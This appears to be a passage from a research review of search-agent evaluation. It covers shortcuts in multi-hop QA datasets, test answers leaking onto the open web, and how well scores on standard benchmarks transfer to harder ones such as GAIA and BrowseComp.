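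One HotpotQA question asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. The intended first step is to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut. But only one person in the paragraphs supplied with the question is best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can find the answer without knowing who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) measured how common such shortcuts were, using a model that scored each sentence separately against the question and so could not combine information from two sentences. The model still picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. This overstates how many questions it could have answered, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers. Trivedi and colleagues later trained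 a model that read only one paragraph before answering, although every question had at least two supporting paragraphs. It reached an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. Without the filter for disconnected questions, the MuSiQue score would have been 59.2.

These results come from small models doing reading comprehension. For HotpotQA, the models chose from ten supplied paragraphs, while a search agent starts with none and has 21 million passages to search. This removes some shortcuts. For example, Wikipedia covers many authors known for satirical novels, so an agent needs Vonnegut's name to find the right one.

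Other shortcuts remain. In an example from Chen and Durrett, the task is to name the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended chain goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi. But the sentence that gives the answer, "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", shares so many words with the question that a search for the whole question could find it in one step.

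A simple test for this is to allow only one search. In Li and colleagues' table, single-pass retrieval with an untrained 7-billion-parameter model reaches 81% of Search-R1's score on HotpotQA, 57% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, and 40% on MuSiQue. A single search can legitimately return both documents, so these percentages don't measure how often agents skip a step. They do show that a second search can improve scores least on HotpotQA. A more direct test would check whether the linking answer, such as Vonnegut's name, ever appears in the agent's reasoning or results. This is easy with MuSiQue, which stores the answer to every step.

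Training can also teach an agent to skip the intended search. In one version of their fictional world, Kabra and colleagues added details such as a date of birth or a hobby to the questions. Some of these details were so rare that a single query containing the full question often found the right article. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent trained on these questions also pasted the whole question into its first search on most real questions, and it did worse on real questions than an agent trained on questions built only from chains of relations.

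One MuSiQue question is what song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The agent that had learned to paste whole questions into its searches did so here, then reworded the question slightly, searched again, and wrongly answered "Too Late for Goodbyes". An agent trained on plain chains found that the performer was Julian Lennon, searched for the song McCartney wrote for him, and answered "Hey Jude". Pasting the question had earned rewards in the fictional world only because the questions there contained very unusual details.

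### Test answers on the open web

An agent that searches the live web can find the test itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels of exposure:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include an address that appears to belong to a benchmark or a collection of test questions.
- **Question context:** a page the agent opens contains the wording of the question or its original source, but no answer.
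- **Explicit answer:** a page contains both the question and its gold answer.

The team detected these with address patterns, text overlap and a language-model judge, respectively. On questions that people had also labelled, its method found 83.3% of the explicit answer leaks, with no false positives. The table shows how often one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, came across an explicit answer on six medical benchmarks. The percentages are calculated from the team's counts.

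| Benchmark | Questions | Questions with a leaked answer | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, subset | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% |

The agent usually answered correctly after finding a leaked answer. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time in the round when it found the leaked answer and 79% of the time one round later. Part of this rise comes from the agent starting to give answers, because a round with no provisional answer counts as wrong. The other two levels had no such effect, and accuracy fell from 28% to 17% after the agent saw a benchmark address.

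Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions with no sign of contamination. The two scores cover different sets of questions, and the score on the 77 has a 95% interval of about plus or minus nine points. Only three of the 149 questions had an explicit answer leak. If the agent would otherwise have got all three wrong, the leaks added 2.0 points.

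MedMCQA gives a better estimate because it has many more leaks. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, leaks raised the overall score by about 2.5 points. That is small next to the 14.9 points the agent gained from web search, but as large as many of the gains papers report for new training methods.

Exposure to an answer doesn't always change the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much.

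The study covers medical exams, so its rates may not apply to the seven search datasets. Agents that search only the 2018 Wikipedia are largely safe from explicit leaks, because encyclopedia passages don't list test questions with their answers, but agents that search with Google can encounter such leaks. Jin and colleagues' agents gained 7 to 14 points on Bamboogle by switching to Google, and some of that gain could come from pages that reproduce the benchmark's public questions. Auditing the pages the agents visited would show how much of the gain came from such pages.

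Question context also means something different for Wikipedia-based datasets such as HotpotQA. Wang and colleagues count it as contamination when an agent finds the article used to write the question, but in HotpotQA the task is to find that article.

### What each control can rule out

| Control | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book score near zero | Answers recalled or guessed without evidence | Guesses from partial evidence, skipped steps, leaked answers |
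| Invented names in the test | Recall of the facts asked about | Low scores caused by documents that are hard to find |
| Fictional training world | Gains from facts learned in training | Gains from answer format, and facts the model knew before training |
| Questions about recent events | Recall, until a newer model has read about them | Pages that are harder for the agent's tools to reach |
| One search only | If scores are no lower, any need for several searches | A skipped step within a longer search |
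| Log of visited pages | Answers copied from pages that the audit recognises | Leaks that the audit misses |

Researchers could run the closed-book and one-search controls on the same questions as the full agent, across the seven standard datasets, and publish the result for each question. They would then know exactly how many answers needed repeated searching. The published averages already allow a partial estimate. On MuSiQue, the Search-R1 agent scores 0.146 and the model trained without search scores 0.072, so at least 7.4% of the questions were answered correctly by Search-R1 but not by the other model. That is about 179 of 2,417 questions, or half of Search-R1's right answers.

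## Whether benchmark scores carry over to harder search tasks

Questions in the seven standard datasets need at most four steps, and an agent can often answer them in one or two searches. Four newer tests, GAIA, xbench-DeepSearch, BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, require much longer searches. If training on Wikipedia questions teaches a general search skill, agents that do well on standard datasets they weren't trained on should also do well on these four tests.

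### Four harder tests

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for general AI assistants, according to *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Search-agent papers usually use only 103 that need no images or other files. Some papers grade the answers by string matching and others use an LLM judge.

xbench-DeepSearch contains open-ended research questions with short answers, which an LLM judge usually grades. Published scores are whole percentages, which fits a set of 100 questions.

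BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. Question writers typically start from an answer and combine clues that only that answer satisfies. An LLM judge grades the agents' answers.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with a fixed corpus. Chen, Ma and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find pages supporting each known answer, and student annotators spent over 400 hours checking them. They kept 830 questions and 100,195 documents, with about six supporting documents per question among many misleading ones. GPT-4.1 originally judged the answers, but *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) describes the current protocol as using Qwen3-32B.

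### The same agents on easy and hard questions

*SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests four agents on seven standard datasets and on the harder GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch. Two of the agents were trained in a fictional world of about 3,600 documents, on questions with up to 12 hops, so all seven standard datasets are out-of-domain for them. The other two are versions of ASearcher, one trained with a local document collection and one with the live web. An LLM judge graded every answer. The agents had one attempt per question on the standard datasets but four on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, where one correct attempt was enough.

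| Agent | Average of seven standard datasets | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SearchGym, 8B | 59.3 | 50.5 | 56 |
| SearchGym, 7B | 58.6 | 42.7 | 49 |
| ASearcher, 7B, local | 56.6 | 26.2 | 43 |
| ASearcher, 7B, web | 54.6 | 38.8 | 32 |

The agents rank in the same order on xbench-DeepSearch as on the standard datasets, but the two ASearcher agents swap ranks on GAIA. The web-trained agent leads by 13 questions on GAIA and trails by 11 on xbench-DeepSearch. Either difference could be due to chance, because the 95% interval around each is about ±13 points if the scores are treated as independent.

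The order of the agents' scores carries over better than the sizes of the gaps between them. On the standard average, the 7-billion-parameter SearchGym agent leads the local ASearcher by two points, and the local ASearcher leads the web ASearcher by two points. On GAIA, the SearchGym agent leads the local ASearcher by 16.5 points, and the local ASearcher trails the web ASearcher by 12.6.

Allowing four attempts also makes the hard tests look easier than they are. If attempts are independent, an agent that scores 42.7% with four attempts would score between 13% and 42.7% with one. The low end applies if every question is equally hard for the agent, and the high end applies if the agent always succeeds on some questions and never on the rest.

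Zhang and colleagues also trained weaker versions of their 7-billion-parameter agent. One skipped the second stage of training, which added questions that combine separate chains of facts. Another trained on all the questions mixed together from the start, and a third had no tool for opening a page. The three performed almost equally on the standard datasets, averaging 53.5, 52.9 and 53.3. But the agent without the second stage scored 28.2% on GAIA, compared with 34.0% and 35.9% for the other two, and 37% on xbench-DeepSearch, compared with 48% and 45%. The standard average apparently didn't reflect a difference that appeared on both harder tests, though on GAIA that difference is only six to eight questions.

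*BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider set of trained agents, with the same retrieval tools and a limit of ten steps. Its own agent, also called BOUND, learned from a larger model's corrections to individual search decisions. Both columns below give exact match in percent, and the standard column averages HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle.

| Agent | Standard multi-hop average | GAIA |
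|---|---:|---:|
| BOUND, 4B | 37.1 | 27.2 |
| R1-Searcher, 7B | 35.7 | 16.5 |
| SimpleDeepSearcher, 7B | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| ORBIT, 4B | 31.5 | 19.4 |
| StepSearch, 7B | 30.2 | 17.5 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 28.8 | 17.5 |

R1-Searcher ranks second on the standard datasets and last on GAIA. The two columns rank the other systems in the same order, except that StepSearch and Search-R1 tie on GAIA. Training on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA helps R1-Searcher's average on the standard datasets, but it also ranks second on MuSiQue, which it was not trained on.

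An untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also scored 16.5% on GAIA when prompted to alternate reasoning and search. It trailed R1-Searcher by 11.5 points and Search-R1 by 7.8 on HotpotQA, but on GAIA it tied with R1-Searcher and was one question behind Search-R1. The trained agents started from an older model, so this comparison doesn't measure what training added, but their clear lead on the standard datasets almost disappeared on GAIA.

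### HotpotQA beside BrowseComp-Plus

The contrast is sharper on BrowseComp-Plus. Hao and colleagues scored a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent and several large general models on HotpotQA. The table compares those scores with BrowseComp-Plus accuracy with the same retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The BrowseComp-Plus figure for DeepSeek-R1 comes from the public leaderboard, as Niu and colleagues report it, and the others come from Chen and colleagues.

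| System | HotpotQA exact match | HotpotQA cover match | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search-R1, 32B | 53.5 | 55.8 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.0 | 56.0 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5 | 60.5 | 28.7 |

Search-R1 ranks first on HotpotQA by exact match but last on BrowseComp-Plus. Answer style explains part of the reversal, because Search-R1 was trained on HotpotQA's short answers and the large models were not. By cover match, all four systems score within 6.5 points on HotpotQA. The large models also followed a simpler and perhaps easier procedure on HotpotQA, using a standard retrieval prompt instead of repeated search. The safest conclusion is that HotpotQA can't distinguish these systems, while BrowseComp-Plus separates them by 25 points.

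With the keyword retriever BM25, Search-R1's BrowseComp-Plus score falls to 3.9%. Untrained Qwen3-32B scores 3.5% with BM25 and 10.4% with the better retriever, and the latter is almost exactly Search-R1's score with that retriever. The small corpus isn't the reason for these low scores, since Search-R1 scored 8.3% with the better retriever when Chen and colleagues enlarged the corpus to 9.8 million documents.

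These comparisons use different starting models. CAFE provides a cleaner comparison because Liu and colleagues tested the same 7-billion-parameter model before and after training. Training raised its scores on the standard datasets by 39.2 points in-domain and 10.3 points out-of-domain, but on BrowseComp-Plus exact match rose by only 3.3 points, from 4.4% to 7.7%. Those gains equal 71%, 16% and 3% of the untrained model's errors. A 3.3-point gain on 830 questions is more than sampling error, so some of the improvement transferred, but most of the gain disappeared with each step away from the training questions.

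BOUND's training improved results on both an easier and a harder search test. It raised exact match on Bamboogle from 28.8% to 42.4% and accuracy on the harder BrowseComp-Plus from 14.9% to 29.6%, a similar gain in percentage points. The training questions came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a synthetic set, not BrowseComp-Plus. Training on fairly ordinary multi-hop questions can therefore help on long searches, at least when a strong teacher corrects individual search decisions.

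### How far the best systems have moved

Frontier models now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions. In Steel.dev's compilation of published results to October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 91.5%, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 91.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 90.8%, each working as a single agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 92.2% with four agents in parallel, and Claude Mythos 5 reaches 93.3% in a multi-agent configuration. Some models can answer part of the test from memory, as *LiveBrowseComp* found, but the gap between these scores and those of Search-R1 and CAFE is still very large. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 had already reached 70.1% in 2025, nearly seven times Search-R1's score.

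Small model size doesn't explain the gap. *Glasseek* (2026) reports BrowseComp scores of 61.6% for an agent with 9 billion parameters and 49.0% for one with 4 billion. The larger agent outscores Gemini 3 Pro, which gets 59.2%. AREX-2, an open agent with 27 billion parameters, scores 84.0% in Steel.dev's list. A year earlier, *DeepDive* (2025) presented 15.3% from a 32-billion-parameter agent as a new standard for open models.

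These newer agents were built for much longer searches than Search-R1, which was trained with four turns per question. AREX-2 can take up to 1,500 turns on a question, and *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) allows its 35-billion-parameter agent up to 300 turns.

### Missing skill or too few turns

The drop may occur because training on standard questions teaches a narrow skill, such as looking up a named person and then a fact about them, which is little use when the question names nobody. Or the skill may be general, but the agents were never trained to use it over dozens of turns and a long transcript.

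Both readings concern finding the evidence, and the low scores do seem to come mostly from difficulty finding it. When Chen and colleagues put all the supporting documents in the prompt, Qwen3-32B answered 83% of BrowseComp-Plus questions, eight times as many as when it had to search. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tool with a language model that wrote a relevant, accurate document for every query. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent then correctly answered about 80% of 400 questions, of which half came from HotpotQA and half from BrowseComp-Plus. Even if it got every HotpotQA question right, it must have answered about 60% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. The simulated search tool is far more helpful than a real one, but the result shows that a small agent can use the evidence once it has it.

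The best evidence that scores on harder search tasks depend on the number of turns comes from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, which has adjustable reasoning effort. At low effort, the 20-billion-parameter version made 1.9 searches per BrowseComp-Plus question and scored 13.4%. At high effort, it made 23.9 searches and scored 34.6%. The parameters were identical, so the model already had abilities that it didn't use in a short search. But high effort also means more reasoning between searches, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the extra turns.

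A higher turn limit would not help Search-R1, however. The 32-billion-parameter agent stopped after an average of 1.7 searches, well short of even the four turns it had trained with. Two searches are usually enough for HotpotQA, so training on its questions may teach an agent to answer after far too few searches for a BrowseComp question.

More searches help only if they find something new. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus and found that accuracy correlated more closely with the share of evidence retrieved than with the number of searches or the amount of text read. The best agents repeated themselves far less. A moderate search budget can be enough for a strong model. In August 2026, OpenRouter measured 89.0% on BrowseComp for Claude Opus 5 with a 25-turn search budget.

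An agent can also spend its turns on the wrong subject. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, the agent has to identify a dormant volcano from several clues and name an insect associated with it. An agent trained to imitate complete searches began researching stick insects and answered "Lord Howe stick insect". BOUND went back to the volcano and correctly answered "Mosquito". When Niu and colleagues removed the part of training that taught the agent to change direction, accuracy fell by 8.4 points on BrowseComp-Plus and exact match fell by 4.8 points on Bamboogle. In longer searches, it matters more that an agent can return to the original question after a false lead, and extra turns alone don't give it that ability.

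Scores also depend on the tools an agent has. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents normally see only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions, no document has the answer in those tokens. A tool for opening whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 10.4% to 11.7%, because that model rarely used the tool.

### A comparison that would separate them

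To separate the two explanations, researchers could train four agents from one model, two on standard multi-hop questions and two on questions built from many clues. Within each pair, one agent would train with a limit of four turns and the other with a limit of 64 and enough context to use them. Researchers would then test all four agents and the untrained model on BrowseComp-Plus with the same tools and a 64-turn limit. If the turn limit in training is the obstacle, the agent trained on standard questions with the long limit should do nearly as well as the long-limit agent trained on harder questions. If the skill learned from standard questions is too narrow, that agent should score about the same as the short-limit agent trained on the same questions.

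SearchGym partly tests whether the kind of practice matters by comparing agents trained with and without a second stage of harder questions. All the agents had up to 16 turns in training and up to 64 in testing. Adding the second stage raised the number of correct answers by 15 on GAIA and 12 on xbench-DeepSearch. This suggests that the kind of practice matters, although the second stage also meant more training.

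The final score alone would leave some outcomes ambiguous. Standard questions may never reward a long search, so an agent could train with a limit of 64 turns and still learn to stop after two. Park and colleagues address this kind of problem in a test where agents search a network of scientific papers to answer multiple-choice questions. They record separately how often an agent opens the needed papers, how often it is right once it has opened them, and how often it runs out of turns or tokens. Gemma-4-31B opened both needed papers on 52% of the two-paper questions and was right on 86% of those, so its main difficulty was finding the papers. The smaller Gemma-4-26B-A4B ran out of tokens on 37% of all questions. The annotated documents in BrowseComp-Plus would allow the same breakdown for the four agents.
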